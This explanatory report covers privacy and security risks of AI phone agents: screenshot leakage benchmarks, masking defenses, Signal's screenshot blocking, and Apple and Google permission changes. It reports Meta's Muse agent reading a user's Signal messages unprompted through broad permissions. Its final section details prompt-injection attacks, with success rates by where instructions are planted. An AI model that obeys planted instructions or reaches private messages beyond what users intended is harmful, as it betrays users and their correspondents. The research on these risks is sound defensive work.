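Until 2026, all these servers were in Apple's own data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some would now run on Google Cloud. According to a passage from the post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, this is for the most demanding work, including "agentic tool-use and complex reasoning". Requests in which Siri does the most on a user's behalf may therefore leave both the phone and Apple's data centers. The models also build on Gemini, under an agreement Google (2026) and Apple announced in January.

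That doesn't mean Google can read the requests. Fierce Network's *Apple tries to prove trust is portable* reports that the new servers combine security features in Nvidia, Intel and Google chips, and that Apple says it retains "complete control" of the software. Because another company owns the building, being able to verify the protection matters more. Apple offers researchers up to $1 million for finding flaws. Users can export a report of the requests their phone has sent to Private Cloud Compute, but they can't inspect the servers.

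### The costs of deep integration

Computer Control shows that a deeply integrated assistant doesn't need broad access to everything, contrary to an assumption in the case for AppAgent. The assistant needs high privilege to start a session, but the session covers a few named apps on a separate display. AppAgent needed no special standing with Google, but its ADB connection covered the whole phone, so the integrated design is clearly better at limiting access.

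An app automation session is only one of the ways Gemini can reach a phone's data and settings. Google's statement that Gemini can't reach the rest of the device makes sense for app automation, but the privacy notice also lists call and message logs, contacts, installed apps and screen content among the data that Gemini's mobile apps may collect, depending on permissions and use. Connected Apps add email and photos. Kerns (2026) reports in *PSA* that on any Pixel running Android 17, Gemini can also find relevant system settings and change several of them after a single tap. Each feature has its own limits, but they all belong to the same assistant, so anyone who misled it or broke into the account behind it could potentially benefit from all of them.

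Google says Gemini starts automating an app only when the user tells it to, but some other assistant features work without a request. Magic Cue runs in the background and offers suggestions unprompted, and Siri AI checks spelling and grammar as people type. Google's overview of AppFunctions also lists "proactive features" among the intended users of apps' functions. To be useful, such features must read personal data before the user asks for anything, so the user has no obvious moment to object. Google says it protects the data behind Magic Cue with isolated processing on the phone and a private cloud service. These measures limit who else can see the data but don't reduce what the assistant itself can see.

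Users also have to take much of the confinement on trust. Google says that key parts of its security architecture are open source and audited by outside experts, and utzcoz's analysis shows that an outsider can examine the Android side. But a software switch controls the strict mode that keeps an assistant inside its target apps, and the public code doesn't show whether that mode is on for a particular phone. The public code also doesn't include Gemini, which decides what to open within an app and what to do with the result.

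Updates can also change the limits. The March code allowed five simultaneous sessions, while Google's current guide allows one. Google may relax another limit. utzcoz found that a session can't start while the phone is locked, but in July, Android Authority's *Locked device?* (2026) reported unreleased text for a feature that would let trusted apps see and operate apps the user has allowed "even if the screen is locked". The user would first have to pair the trusted app with the phone by entering a PIN. Google may never release the feature, but if it does, an assistant could carry out tasks on a phone that nobody is looking at.

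## How much private information do the agent's screenshots expose?

A screen-driven agent sends screenshots to its model, which usually runs on another company's servers. These screenshots can show much more than the task requires. In an example from *CAPED*, a user asks the agent to send a beach photo to Bob. While looking for the photo and the chat, the agent also captures recent contacts, previews of other people's messages, and unrelated pictures and files.

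Incidental exposure is the capture of private content that was on the screen but that the task did not need. It requires neither an attacker nor a mistake by the agent. What counts as incidental depends on the task. For example, an agent needs Bob's name to send a message to Bob, but not to send one to Alice. Encryption doesn't prevent incidental exposure, because the phone has already decrypted whatever it displays. Shivam reports in *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy* that tests found Meta's Muse agent could retrieve messages from the encrypted app Signal.

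The person holding a phone is normally its owner, but a screen-driven agent's screenshots go to someone else. Incidental exposure therefore weakens the argument that the agent gets only what a person holding the phone could see.

### One tea order, counted

As an illustration, suppose an assistant orders a large jasmine tea by function call and already knows which branch is nearest the user's office. It sends the tea app five details: the drink, the size, the quantity, the branch, and pickup rather than delivery. The app returns an order number, a price, and a pickup time. The shop already has the user's name and card on file, so the assistant doesn't need to send them.

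A screen-driven agent might take eight screenshots for the same order.

| Screenshot | Details the order needs | Private details it doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| Home screen | None, only the tea app's icon | A bank's app, a diabetes app, a job interview in the calendar widget |
| Tea app's front page | None, only the menu button | Full name, loyalty balance, home address |
| Menu | Drink | Recommendations based on past orders |
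| Drink page | Size | A message banner with the sender's name and the text |
| Branch list | Branch | Current location, a saved address labeled "Mom" |
| Basket | Quantity, price | None |
| Checkout | Pickup | Phone number, email address, last four digits of the card |
| Confirmation | Order number, time ready | The previous order |
| **Total** | **8** | **15** |

The model receives the eight details in the function call, plus fifteen others. The shop may need some of those fifteen, such as the phone number, but choosing where to tap doesn't require them. Gemini's separate virtual display should keep the home screen and the message banner out of the screenshots, which would remove five of the fifteen, but the other ten come from the tea app.

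### What a model can work out from the pictures

*PriMobiBench* measures how much a model provider, or anyone else who obtained the screenshots, could learn about users from routine tasks. The researchers invented 50 users and gave each 25 private attributes, including a phone number, an income level and a mental-health status. An agent then carried out tasks in 16 Android apps, such as adding a product to an Amazon basket or ordering a dish through Uber Eats. The researchers planted details about the users on the screens, mostly by entering them in the apps. They used an image generator to add about a third of the details to the finished screenshots. The 320 runs averaged 11.4 screenshots each and contained 2,960 planted details in total.

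The benchmark measures leakage in two ways. The recognition rate is the share of planted details that a model correctly reports when it looks through the screenshots. The profiling rate is the share of user attributes that the model gets right when it combines what it found into a description of the user. GPT-5-mini judged the answers and agreed with human annotators in 98.5% of the 400 cases checked. Both rates measure what a provider could extract by asking a model, not what any provider actually does.

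| Model | Planted details recognized | Profile attributes correct | Correct when the screen shows the attribute directly | Correct when the model must infer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 43.8% | 40.1% | 58.9% | 25.9% |
| Gemma3-27B | 65.2% | 47.6% | 62.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5VL-72B | 75.4% | 56.2% | 81.7% | 37.0% |
| GLM-4.5V | 70.7% | 60.3% | 76.2% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.5% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 59.1% |

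The recognition rates in the table come from the paper's masking experiment. The rates in its main comparison are lower, including 74.7% for GPT-5-mini. The table's higher figure for GPT-5-mini fits the paper's other checks better. The model recognized 81.2% of the private details in unaltered screenshots annotated by people, which also suggests that planting details did not make the test artificially easy. On iPhone screenshots, it recognized 78.6% and got 65.2% of the profile right.

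The last column matters most for privacy because it covers facts that no single screen shows. For example, a model can guess someone's occupation from their installed apps, or their income level from past purchases. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, got more than half of these facts right. Stronger models in the test were generally better at inference, so the best current ones can probably extract more.

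Profiles also improve as screenshots accumulate. When the researchers combined runs from several apps for the same user, every model filled in more attributes. In a separate test, they gave each invented user four tasks in sequence and changed a few habits or preferences between them. GPT-5-mini detected 68.3% of the 451 changes. The researchers chose tasks that would show the new details on screen, so an agent used for only one kind of task would reveal less. Still, the test shows that an agent in regular use could keep a profile up to date.

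People are not very good at spotting this kind of exposure. In one study, 16 participants viewed sequences of screenshots and said which types of information might leak. Models correctly inferred 32% of the attributes that participants rated as low risk or were unsure about. A user who watches the agent carefully may therefore notice the phone number on the checkout page but miss what a model could infer from the recommendations.

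### Covering the private parts

To limit exposure, software can mask private areas of a screenshot before it leaves the phone, but it has to find them first, which current models do poorly. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 4,080 screenshots from real agent runs on phones and PCs, in which people had marked the private areas. On Android, the models correctly judged whether a screenshot contained anything private 89.0% of the time on average, but they found only 52.9% of the individual private items. They found and correctly classified only 8.8% of the items by type, level of risk and whether the task needed them.

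Inferred facts were the hardest to find, and software can't mask a clue it doesn't recognize. Qwen3.5, a large open model, found 2.4% of the items in that category across phones and PCs and labeled none of them fully correctly.

Masks can also hide what the agent needs. On 970 Android screenshots, Wang and colleagues found that black boxes over private areas cut the tapping accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 97.9% to 77.5%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 96.5% to 70.6%. They suggest having a remote model plan the next step from the masked screenshot while a local model finds the right button in the original. Masking seems to harm planning less than tapping. Claude's plans on Android scored 2.98 out of 4 for similarity to those it made from unmasked screenshots. However, this test used recorded runs and did not measure whether the tasks would have succeeded.

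*PriMobiBench* tested a more selective mask. A model with 8 billion parameters divided each screenshot into elements and pixelated those it classified as both private and unnecessary for the task. The mask lowered GPT-5-mini's recognition rate from 82.5% to 57.1% and its profiling rate from 69.5% to 47.2%. Four agents (UI-TARS-1.5-7B, GUI-Owl-7B, AutoGLM-Phone-9B and Mobile-Agent-v3) chose the expected action 6% to 10% less often on the masked screenshots than on the originals.

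Masking every private element, rather than only those the agents didn't need, protected somewhat more but lowered their performance by 15% to 20%. The paper's summary combines results from these two versions of the mask. The reduction in profiling of up to 58% is the best result from masking everything private, while the performance loss of about 8% is typical of the selective version.

Speed is a bigger obstacle for now. The selective mask took 19.7 seconds per screenshot on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card. Masking a dozen screenshots for a tea order would take almost four minutes.

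### Releasing only what the task needs

CAPED hides the contents of sensitive screens by default and reveals only what the task needs. Before the agent starts, a small local language model turns the request into a list of what the agent may need, with an app, a subject and a type for each entry. For example, "Send a message to Bob in WhatsApp" becomes WhatsApp, Bob, person. CAPED also replaces Bob's name with a placeholder so the request doesn't reveal it to the remote model.

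It then processes each screenshot in three stages:

1. It identifies the app and, where it can, the page. Settings and games count as public, so everything stays visible. In galleries, maps and financial apps, it hides images but leaves text. In messages, contacts, social feeds and health apps, and on the home screen, it hides both.
2. It divides the picture into text, icons and images, and looks for anything that matches the list. It reveals text that names the subject or is close to it in meaning. It reveals an image only if a local vision model confirms that the image shows the subject or is a navigation button.
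3. It covers whatever remains hidden with solid blocks, puts placeholders over names in the visible text, and sends the result to the remote agent.

To test this, the researchers planted private facts in 28 tasks and gave each fact a weight. A shopping preference counted 1, the content of a private message 2, and a medication or a financial matter 3. The leakage score ignores facts that the task required:

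leakage = total weight of the unneeded facts that the screenshots revealed ÷ total weight of all the unneeded facts

For example, if a run contained one fact of each weight and revealed only the medication, its score would be 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. An AI judge searched each run's screenshots for the planted facts. The researchers averaged the scores over successful runs only, so a method got no credit for hiding so much that the agent never reached the private pages.

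With unprotected screenshots, the agent completed 24 of the 28 tasks and average leakage was 0.766. Replacing only names and other sensitive text reduced leakage only to 0.752, because other revealing content stayed visible. In one task in a mock shopping app, the user wanted sunglasses, but the page also showed recommendations for pregnancy and baby products, which remained after names were removed. CAPED reduced leakage to 0.268, and the agent completed 25 tasks. A version that ignored what the task needed reduced leakage to 0.028, but the agent completed only nine tasks.

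The improvement was much smaller in real services, where leakage fell from 0.433 to 0.347 across nine tasks in Gmail, Google Drive and Google Photos. These apps show the target beside other private material, such as other emails or thumbnails of medical and legal documents. Nine tasks are too few for firm conclusions, but they are closer to what a user would ask for than the tasks in the mock apps.

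The protection, CAPED, also makes the agent less capable. The agent GUI-Owl-7B completed 77 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks without CAPED and 64 with it. It failed 19 tasks only with CAPED on and six only with it off. After inspecting the 19, the researchers attributed seven to CAPED and the rest to problems in the test setup or to failures that the agent could avoid on another attempt. CAPED usually caused trouble because the altered screenshot led the agent to take a different path, which sometimes used up its allotted steps, rather than because a mask covered a necessary button.

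In these tests, the protection took about 2.3 seconds of an average 10.8-second step, plus 5.7 seconds at the start of each task. The prototype ran on a computer with help from a server, so its speed and battery use on a phone are still unknown.

Two weaknesses would affect the tea order. An open-ended request, such as "check my latest order", gives the system no specific subject to match, so it has to reveal much more of the app. *CAPED* identifies such requests as the main source of remaining leakage. The prototype also treats any app its rules don't cover as public. If the tea app were one of these, the remote model could receive the home address and the saved location labeled "Mom", unless the system happened to replace them with placeholders.

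Asking the user could resolve some unclear cases. *MaskClaw* (2026) proposes a local layer that allows a screenshot, masks it, or asks the user, and that learns from the user's behavior. CAPED also lets the agent ask to see a hidden area, but in its tests a program approved these requests automatically. No test has yet measured how often people would have to answer such questions or whether they would read them.

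### Keeping the model on the phone

If the agent's model ran on the phone, the screenshots wouldn't have to leave it. A smaller model, GUI-Owl-7B, already scores 66.4% on AndroidWorld, while the best system listed in *PriMobiBench* scores 84.5% using cloud models. But 7 billion parameters is still a lot for a phone, and according to *CAPED*, the published instructions for GUI-Owl are written for server-class hardware.

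With a local model, the agent doesn't have to send screenshots to the cloud, but it still captures just as much of the screen. The screenshots could remain in the agent's logs or leave the phone in an error report. The privacy benefit also disappears whenever the agent sends a difficult step to a stronger model in the cloud.

| Remedy | What the remote model can still learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
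| Replacing names and other text | Photos, recommendations, which apps the user has | Little effect on task success in the 28-task test |
| Masking private areas | Anything the detector misses, private details the task needs, facts inferred from what remains | Less accurate taps, slow processing |
| Task-based release | Content the task needs, private items close to it, much of the app for open-ended requests | 13 fewer AndroidWorld tasks completed |
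| Model on the phone | Nothing, if every step stays on the phone | Weaker models, heavy use of memory and processing power |

Masking every private detail in a screenshot still leaves the layout visible. A diabetes app is recognizable even with every reading covered, and opening it each morning reveals a routine. CAPED decides what to hide in each screenshot separately and keeps no record of what earlier ones revealed, so small clues across screenshots can add up to a fact that it would have hidden on a single page.

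### After the upload

The provider's terms and the user's settings determine what happens to an uploaded screenshot. Google warns that the screenshots Gemini takes while operating an app "can include any info visible in the app". If the user's "Keep activity" setting is on, Google uses screenshots to improve its services, and trained reviewers, who see only a subset of chats, look at them. The rule is stricter for Gemini Live, the voice mode, where by default Google doesn't use the screens users share to improve its services.

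Google keeps reviewed material for up to three years, even if the user deletes the activity it came from. Google separates the material from the user's account before service providers see it, but a screenshot of a checkout page may still contain a name, a phone number and an address.

With "Keep activity" off, Google stores new chats for 72 hours and doesn't train its models on them unless the user submits feedback. Human reviewers may still see some of these chats for safety reasons. Turning the setting off also disables some Connected Apps, including Google Workspace. A tea order made by function call would follow similar rules but give Google much less data to keep than one made using screenshots.

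OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes how the company handles screenshots from an agent that operates a web browser rather than phone apps. OpenAI keeps the screenshots until the user deletes the chat, then removes them from its systems within 90 days. It uses them to improve its models on Plus and Pro plans if the user has opted in, but not on business plans by default. OpenAI limits access to authorized staff who need it for their work, and logs each access.

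Whether OpenAI's or Google's retention terms are better depends on whether the user deletes chats. If the user never deletes anything, OpenAI keeps the screenshots indefinitely, whereas Google deletes saved activity after 18 months by default. If the user deletes a chat the same day, OpenAI promises to remove it within three months, while Google may keep anything its reviewers have already seen for years.

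ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, claims that its Doubao phone assistant uses uploaded screenshots only to understand the screen and doesn't store them in the cloud, according to a statement that GMT8 Press published in translation. The company also claims that sensitive user data is not used for training, according to Phala's *Doubao Phone*, a translation of the assistant's privacy white paper.

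Information in a screenshot can spread even if the screenshot isn't stored. Lawfare describes a viral video in which a Doubao phone user's bank balance also appeared on other devices logged in to the same Doubao account. Other users then found card balances and outstanding bills in the same way. The assistant may have read the balance from the screen, included it in a reply, and synced the conversation across devices. If so, the balance would have remained in the chat history even if ByteDance had deleted every screenshot.

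## Can an app such as Signal keep agents from reading its messages?

The messaging app Signal uses end-to-end encryption. The sender's phone encrypts each message, and only the devices of the people in the conversation hold the keys to decrypt it. Signal's servers pass the message on but can't read it.

Signal's encryption doesn't protect messages on the screen, because the app must decrypt them for a person to read. The operating system then controls what else on the phone can see the text. Shivam points to notifications, screenshots, accessibility services and files as possible ways for it to leave the app. An agent with the right permission can use them without obtaining a key or attacking Signal's servers.

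Signal can do little to keep agents from reading its messages because it is an ordinary app in a sandbox. According to Computer Weekly's *AI for Good*, Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, told a United Nations summit in 2025 that Signal can guarantee privacy at the app level, but agents often work at the operating system level. Whittaker's example was an agent that books a restaurant and tells the user's friends. It needs access to the browser, contacts and messages, which the system normally keeps apart. Nolan reported in *AI agents are an 'existential threat' to secure messaging* (2025) that Whittaker was still making this argument that November.

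### How Meta's agent read Signal messages

Meta released its AI agent Muse in September 2026, and people had downloaded it more than 10 million times by November. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a Reuters investigation, reports that a Meta employee used Muse on her own phone, and it reminded her, without being asked, to reply to a Signal message from her sister. She wrote in an internal post that she definitely hadn't given it access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse's default setup on Android included permission to read notifications.

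Reuters shared her description with staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's impact on society. Working with Reuters, they asked Muse to read Signal messages on different operating systems. Meta offers a "Connector" for linking apps to Muse, but on two of the systems Muse bypassed it and used permissions from its initial setup.

- On an Android phone, Muse retrieved the text through its access to notifications.
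- On a Mac, it used accessibility and screenshot tools. The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* adds that it navigated to Signal, captured the chats, extracted the text from the pictures and reproduced the messages in its own app.
- On an iPhone, the same requests failed, which fits the tight limits that iOS places on outside apps.

Muse worked through the screen only on the Mac. On Android it had notification access, so it didn't need to open Signal. Notification access exposes only incoming messages, and only as much of each as the alert shows. An agent that can open Signal and scroll could also read old conversations.

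Meta called the cases Reuters raised "isolated incidents". It said that Muse has to see and interact with people's devices to work for them, and that it can reach other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant. Google made a similar point about Android notifications. Even if both companies are right about the permission, the employee could also be right that she never agreed to this, because someone who approves notification access while setting up an assistant may not realize that it covers the text of encrypted messages.

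The tests show that Muse could read Signal messages when asked to, but not how often it does so unprompted. The main evidence of unprompted reading is the employee's own account. Other staff reported that Muse had sent them bank balances that weren't theirs. Meta attributed many of the apparent account mix-ups to hallucination, the tendency of AI models to make things up, and Reuters couldn't determine whether the balances were real. Hallucination doesn't explain the Signal case well, because the testers reproduced the access and identified the permissions that allowed it.

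### One person's agent can expose the whole conversation

The employee's sister had even less say in this. She had sent a message to one person over an encrypted service, and a Meta product read it. She may never have installed Muse or seen its permission screens.

Every participant's device holds a readable copy of a chat, so an agent on any one of them can expose everyone's messages. A user's Signal settings can't prevent this on other people's devices. Signal's support page *Screen Security* warns that blocking screenshots works only on the user's own device. *Signal Takes a Radical Step to Block Gemini and Siri*, from It's FOSS, notes that the outcome depends on each person's phone, system version and settings.

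The risk therefore grows with the size of the group. Suppose each of ten members independently has a one-in-ten chance of using an agent that reads the chat. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If one member makes sure no agent can read their own phone, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%.

An agent's copy of a message can also outlast the original. Signal lets people set messages to disappear after a chosen time, but the timer doesn't affect text that other software has already copied. Microsoft's Recall feature takes screenshots every few seconds and stores their text in a searchable database. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Signal has warned that Recall could keep disappearing messages indefinitely. If an agent sends a chat to a server, the server could also keep the messages after they disappear from Signal.

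Private messaging has always required trusting the other person, who can photograph the screen or repeat what they read. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* makes this point and argues that AI amplifies the risk. It seems new that a trustworthy friend can pass on a conversation without meaning to or even noticing. In an October statement quoted in Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'*, Apple warned that giving an app access to everything on a Mac can also compromise the privacy of the people the Mac's owner communicates with.

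### What Signal blocks, and where

On 20 November 2026, two days after Reuters published its investigation, Signal announced new protections in a blog post by Whittaker. They mainly target the assistants built into phones, including Siri AI and Gemini. Whittaker said these assistants "scan" the screen to learn about the user, according to International Business Times' *Signal Blocks Screenshots by Default to Stop Siri and Gemini AI Agents*. The assistants may store what they find on the phone or on a remote server, where Signal has no control over it.

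On iPhones with iOS 27, Signal has a "Block Siri AI" setting, which is on by default from version 8.37. It blocks screenshots and screen recordings inside Signal, so Siri can't read messages from an image of the screen. It also hides the app in the app switcher. When a user tries to take a screenshot, Signal offers to turn the protection off, either entirely or for ten minutes.

On Android, from version 8.35.1, Signal detects when an AI assistant tries to read its screen and then turns on Screen security, an older setting that blocks screenshots. According to Help Net Security's *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages*, Signal doesn't block screenshots from the start because, on many manufacturers' phones, an app that has disabled them can't reliably detect attempts to take one. Signal would then be unable to explain the failure or offer to lift the block, and users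 might think their phone was broken. It is unclear whether the attempt that triggers the protection already captures something.

Help Net Security's reporter tried to take a screenshot in Signal and got only the app's logo on a white background. This confirms that the block works on an ordinary screenshot, but it doesn't test the block against Siri or Gemini.

Whittaker described the protections as incomplete. They depend on detection that doesn't work on every version of Android, and they don't stop an agent from retrieving content already stored on the device. Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* points out that they also don't stop outside agents from reading notifications, which is what Muse did on Android.

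Signal's protection is still weakest on the Mac. TechRadar's *Signal can now block AI agents out of your private chats* quotes a footnote to Whittaker's post: "We cannot reliably block screenshots on macOS." According to Signal, Apple's protections there apply to continuous screen recording but not to single screenshots, and the newer tools work only for streaming and other copy-protected media.

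### What hiding the screen costs

Blocking screenshots also prevents innocent uses. People save an address or a joke, and someone who receives threats may need a record of them. When Signal began blocking screenshots on Windows 11 to keep Recall out, jlund's *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (2025), a post on Signal's blog, warned that screen readers and magnifiers for people with impaired vision might stop working properly. Signal had used a flag that film and television services use to prevent copying, and the flag can't block Recall while exempting a magnifier. Users can turn the block off, but only after a warning.

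On Android, a screen reader normally gets its text from the accessibility tree, so it can still read a Signal chat when screenshots are blocked. An agent with accessibility access can read the same tree. Blocking screenshots would have deprived AppAgent of screenshots but probably left it much of the text in its XML file.

Since Android 14, developers can also mark part of a screen as sensitive for accessibility services. Only services declared as accessibility tools can then read or act on that part, so a blind person's screen reader still works there but a general-purpose agent does not. This protection relies on the same declaration as Advanced Protection Mode, so a falsely declared agent would still have access. It could also block a tool that a disabled user depends on if the developer never declared it an accessibility tool.

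Apps can also limit what their notifications reveal. Signal lets users hide the sender's name and the text, which would have left Muse with little to read on the Android phone. The user then has to open the app to find out whether a message is urgent.

| Defense | Agents it hampers | What it leaves open | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking screenshots | Those that work from pictures of the screen | Notifications, stored files, Android's accessibility tree | No saved images of chats; trouble for some magnifiers and screen readers |
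| Marking content as sensitive on Android | Those that use an accessibility service without the accessibility-tool label | Screenshots taken by other means, notifications | Some unlabeled helper apps stop working |
| Hiding notification text | Those with notification access | Anything visible in the open app | Alerts that don't show who wrote or why |

An app would need all three protections to cover the main ways an agent can read its messages, and its users would have to put up with the drawbacks of all three. Most people would probably switch at least one off.

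### What Apple and Google have changed

Apple lets users keep its own assistant out of particular apps. According to It's FOSS, which cites the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, iOS 27.2 added an "Excluded Apps" list, and Siri AI can't read any app on it. Signal advises macOS 27 users to add Signal to the equivalent list on the Mac. Help Net Security describes the Mac list more narrowly, as protection from Siri's "proactive" access, meaning access the user didn't ask for.

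The list doesn't affect Muse or any other outside agent. An app also can't add itself to the list, so Signal has to persuade each person in a conversation to find the setting. The foundation welcomed Apple's list in October but said that Google's comparable controls were still hard to understand, according to Realtid's *Signal stänger ute Siri och Gemini*.

Apple is splitting up a very broad permission that outside agents can use on the Mac. According to International Business Times' *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*, the old permission let an app read and send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control other apps. macOS 27.3 has one permission for assistive technology and another, called System & App Protection Override, for apps that automate other apps. With the second, a user can let an agent work in Mail but not in Messages, or require it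 to ask every time.

The menu bar also shows an indicator when one app is controlling another. Early testers complained that they couldn't dismiss it, even for window managers they had already approved, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026). Their annoyance is understandable, but the indicator would be of little use if an agent's maker could persuade people to hide it.

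Reuters overstated this update's effect by reporting that it "effectively closed" the route Muse had used on the Mac. Apple announced the change on 16 November in a test version, with the public release expected in December. It applies only to new requests, so someone who had already given Muse broad access would keep exposing their chats until they changed the setting themselves. The new permission also gives agents similar abilities, with more warnings.

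Android 17 restricts access to messages more directly, though perhaps not to Signal's. Google lists a change called "Restricted message access", under which most apps can no longer access end-to-end encrypted messages. The one-line entry doesn't specify which messages are covered or which apps are exempt. The change probably covers encrypted texts that the phone's standard messaging app keeps in a store shared with other apps, because the sandbox already protects Signal's own files. If so, it would not stop an agent from reading a Signal notification or an open chat.

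Google's list also shows that Android 17's three-hour delay on one-time codes applies only to apps built for that version, so apps built for older versions can avoid it for now. The restriction on encrypted messages applies to all apps.

### Why Signal objects to both kinds of agent

Signal complains that people grant Muse a permission for one purpose and the agent uses it for another. Whittaker wrote that accessibility settings should not be "a skeleton key that provides access to AI agents". The operating system can fix this problem, since it stands between Muse and Signal and can narrow or refuse access. The failed requests on the iPhone suggest that this works.

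Signal worries more about assistants built into the operating system than about outside agents. It can hide its screen from Siri AI only by using a screenshot control that Apple provides and enforces, and Apple could change that control in any update. When an outside agent misuses a permission, Signal can appeal to Apple as a neutral party, but Apple has its own interest in how much Siri can read.

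Apple and Google can reply that they protect the data their assistants collect, and Apple's Private Cloud Compute does make it much harder for anyone to misuse a request on the server. Signal answers that the platform companies would still decide how much privacy people get. This objection is reasonable even if the servers work exactly as Apple describes, because the people in a Signal chat agreed that only their own devices would be able to read it, and sending the chat to a secure server still lets another machine read it.

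Signal wants the platforms to give developers a documented way to keep AI out of their apps, covering the screen, files, notifications and other system features. It also wants better documentation of what assistants collect, which its developers spent months working out for themselves. Its third request is for tools to restrict outside agents' use of accessibility permissions. Android's marker for sensitive content already does part of this. Signal says it is "cautiously optimistic" about its talks with Google and Apple.

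Signal can already stop agents from calling its functions by declaring none. It loses that choice when an agent reads the screen instead, whether the agent is Siri, Muse or AppAgent. An agent that works with any app is convenient for its user, but it can read Signal messages without the consent of the app or of the other people in the chat.

A general right for apps to opt out of agent access would have drawbacks, because every app could use it. Some banks and retailers already block agents, and Whittaker has noted that a company like Spotify also has commercial reasons to keep its data from other companies' agents. A tea shop might block agents so that customers keep seeing its offers, but customers who find the app hard to use would then lose an agent's help. A messaging app has a stronger case for blocking agents, because its users' agents also read what other people wrote. Even so, Signal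 lets each user turn off its new protection, and the other people in the chat can't prevent it.

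## Can words on the screen take control of the agent?

An attacker can use prompt injection against a phone agent without breaking into anything. Anyone can write a product review, an email or a social media post, and when an agent opens it, the attacker's words enter the model's input along with the user's request.

### From a review to a tap

Suppose a stranger posts a review of the jasmine tea that includes an instruction for AI agents. When the agent opens the tea's page to choose a size, the model should tap "Large", but the instruction in the review is to do something else. The model has no reliable way to tell that the review has less authority than the user's request. If it picks the wrong action, the tea app treats the resulting touch like any other.

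The attack doesn't need a malicious app, so the sandbox has nothing to block. An attacker who posts a review can't choose whose agent will read it but can guess what the agent is doing, since an agent on a tea page is probably buying tea. With an email or a text message, the attacker can target a particular person.

Depending on the agent, the model receives the review as pixels in a screenshot, as text in the accessibility tree alongside the labels of the page's buttons, or both.

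### How often do agents follow planted text?

*Hijacking JARVIS* measured this with a tool that replaces text in a running app only where an outsider could normally write, such as in a post or a product description. The tool changes both the screenshot and the accessibility tree. The researchers ran seven agents, mostly on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, through 58 tasks in eight apps on a simulated Android phone. They also built a larger set of single-step tests from 210 screenshots of 14 commercial apps. The planted text was meant to make the agent tap something, leave the page or end the task early.

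Bare commands worked 9.8% of the time on average in the full tasks. Commands that also mentioned the user's task worked 24.8% of the time, and text written by experts, some of it made to look like a message from the app or the system, worked 28.8% of the time. The small difference between the last two figures is worrying because software can produce task-related commands easily and in bulk.

Expert-written texts meant to end the task early succeeded most often, at 43.1%. Those meant to cause a tap succeeded 34.9% of the time, and those meant to make the agent leave the page only 8.5%. In a smaller test of 18 tasks with one agent, repeating the same text in several places didn't help the attacker, but combining all three aims raised the success rate to 83.3%.

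*MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models using only screenshots. It started with 96 screenshots from ten popular apps and used AI models to add text, in each app's own style, to places where users can write. This produced 1,111 altered screenshots with 11 attacker aims. The models took the attacker's intended action between 23.0% (Qwen3-VL-32B) and 30.2% (GPT-4o mini) of the time.

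Attack success depended more on the app than on the model, and most of all on what the attacker wanted the agent to do. Averaged across models, attacks succeeded 43% of the time in Amazon and 20% in TikTok, roughly in line with the share of the page taken up by other users' text. Requests that resembled ordinary app instructions, such as waiting or opening a link, succeeded up to 88% of the time. Attempts to redirect the agent within the page or get it to enable a permission succeeded 17% to 26% of the time, and requests for unusual gestures succeeded least often.

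Each *MIRAGE* test covered a single step, so the results don't show whether an agent would have recovered at the next step or caused any harm. *MIRAGE* also didn't run the same tasks on unaltered screenshots. Some of the wrong actions may therefore have been ordinary mistakes that happened to match the attacker's aim.

Filtering out suspicious-looking text may not be a reliable defense, because *MIRAGE* found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how realistic an altered screenshot looked and whether the attack worked. In the same study, a small model asked to spot altered screenshots caught 58.7% of them but also flagged 36.5% of the genuine ones. At that rate, a tea order with a dozen screenshots would almost always set off at least one false alarm.

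### Which parts of the phone can carry instructions?

Agents also read text other than reviews and posts. In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) used real Android phones to compare nine places to plant instructions. They tested two agents, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, which rely mainly on the accessibility tree. They ran each agent with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B, and repeated every combination five times, for 420 trials.

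In eight of the nine places, the planted text was an instruction to open the phone's settings, find the build number and include it in the answer. The build number is harmless because it only identifies the version of Android. But an agent that looks it up while summarizing a grocery list has accepted a new task from someone other than its user.

| Where the instruction was | MobileRun, Gemma | MobileRun, Qwen | Mobile-Use, Gemma | Mobile-Use, Qwen |
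|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| Overlay in the browser, during a browser task | 75% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| Browser overlay, during a task in another app | 50% | 5% | 60% | 0% |
| Hidden accessibility text | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| Terms and conditions on a webpage | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Description of a calendar event | 70% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Grocery list in a notes app | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
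| Notes field of a contact | 85% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| MobileRun's stored guide to an app | 100% | 100% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| **Average** | **82.2%** | **54.4%** | **75.0%** | **15.0%** |

Each percentage is the share of trials in which the attack fully succeeded. Each Mobile-Use figure comes from only five trials, so the zeros are weak evidence of safety. The difference between the models is more convincing, because the attacks succeeded less often on Qwen than on Gemma in every comparison except two ties in MobileRun.

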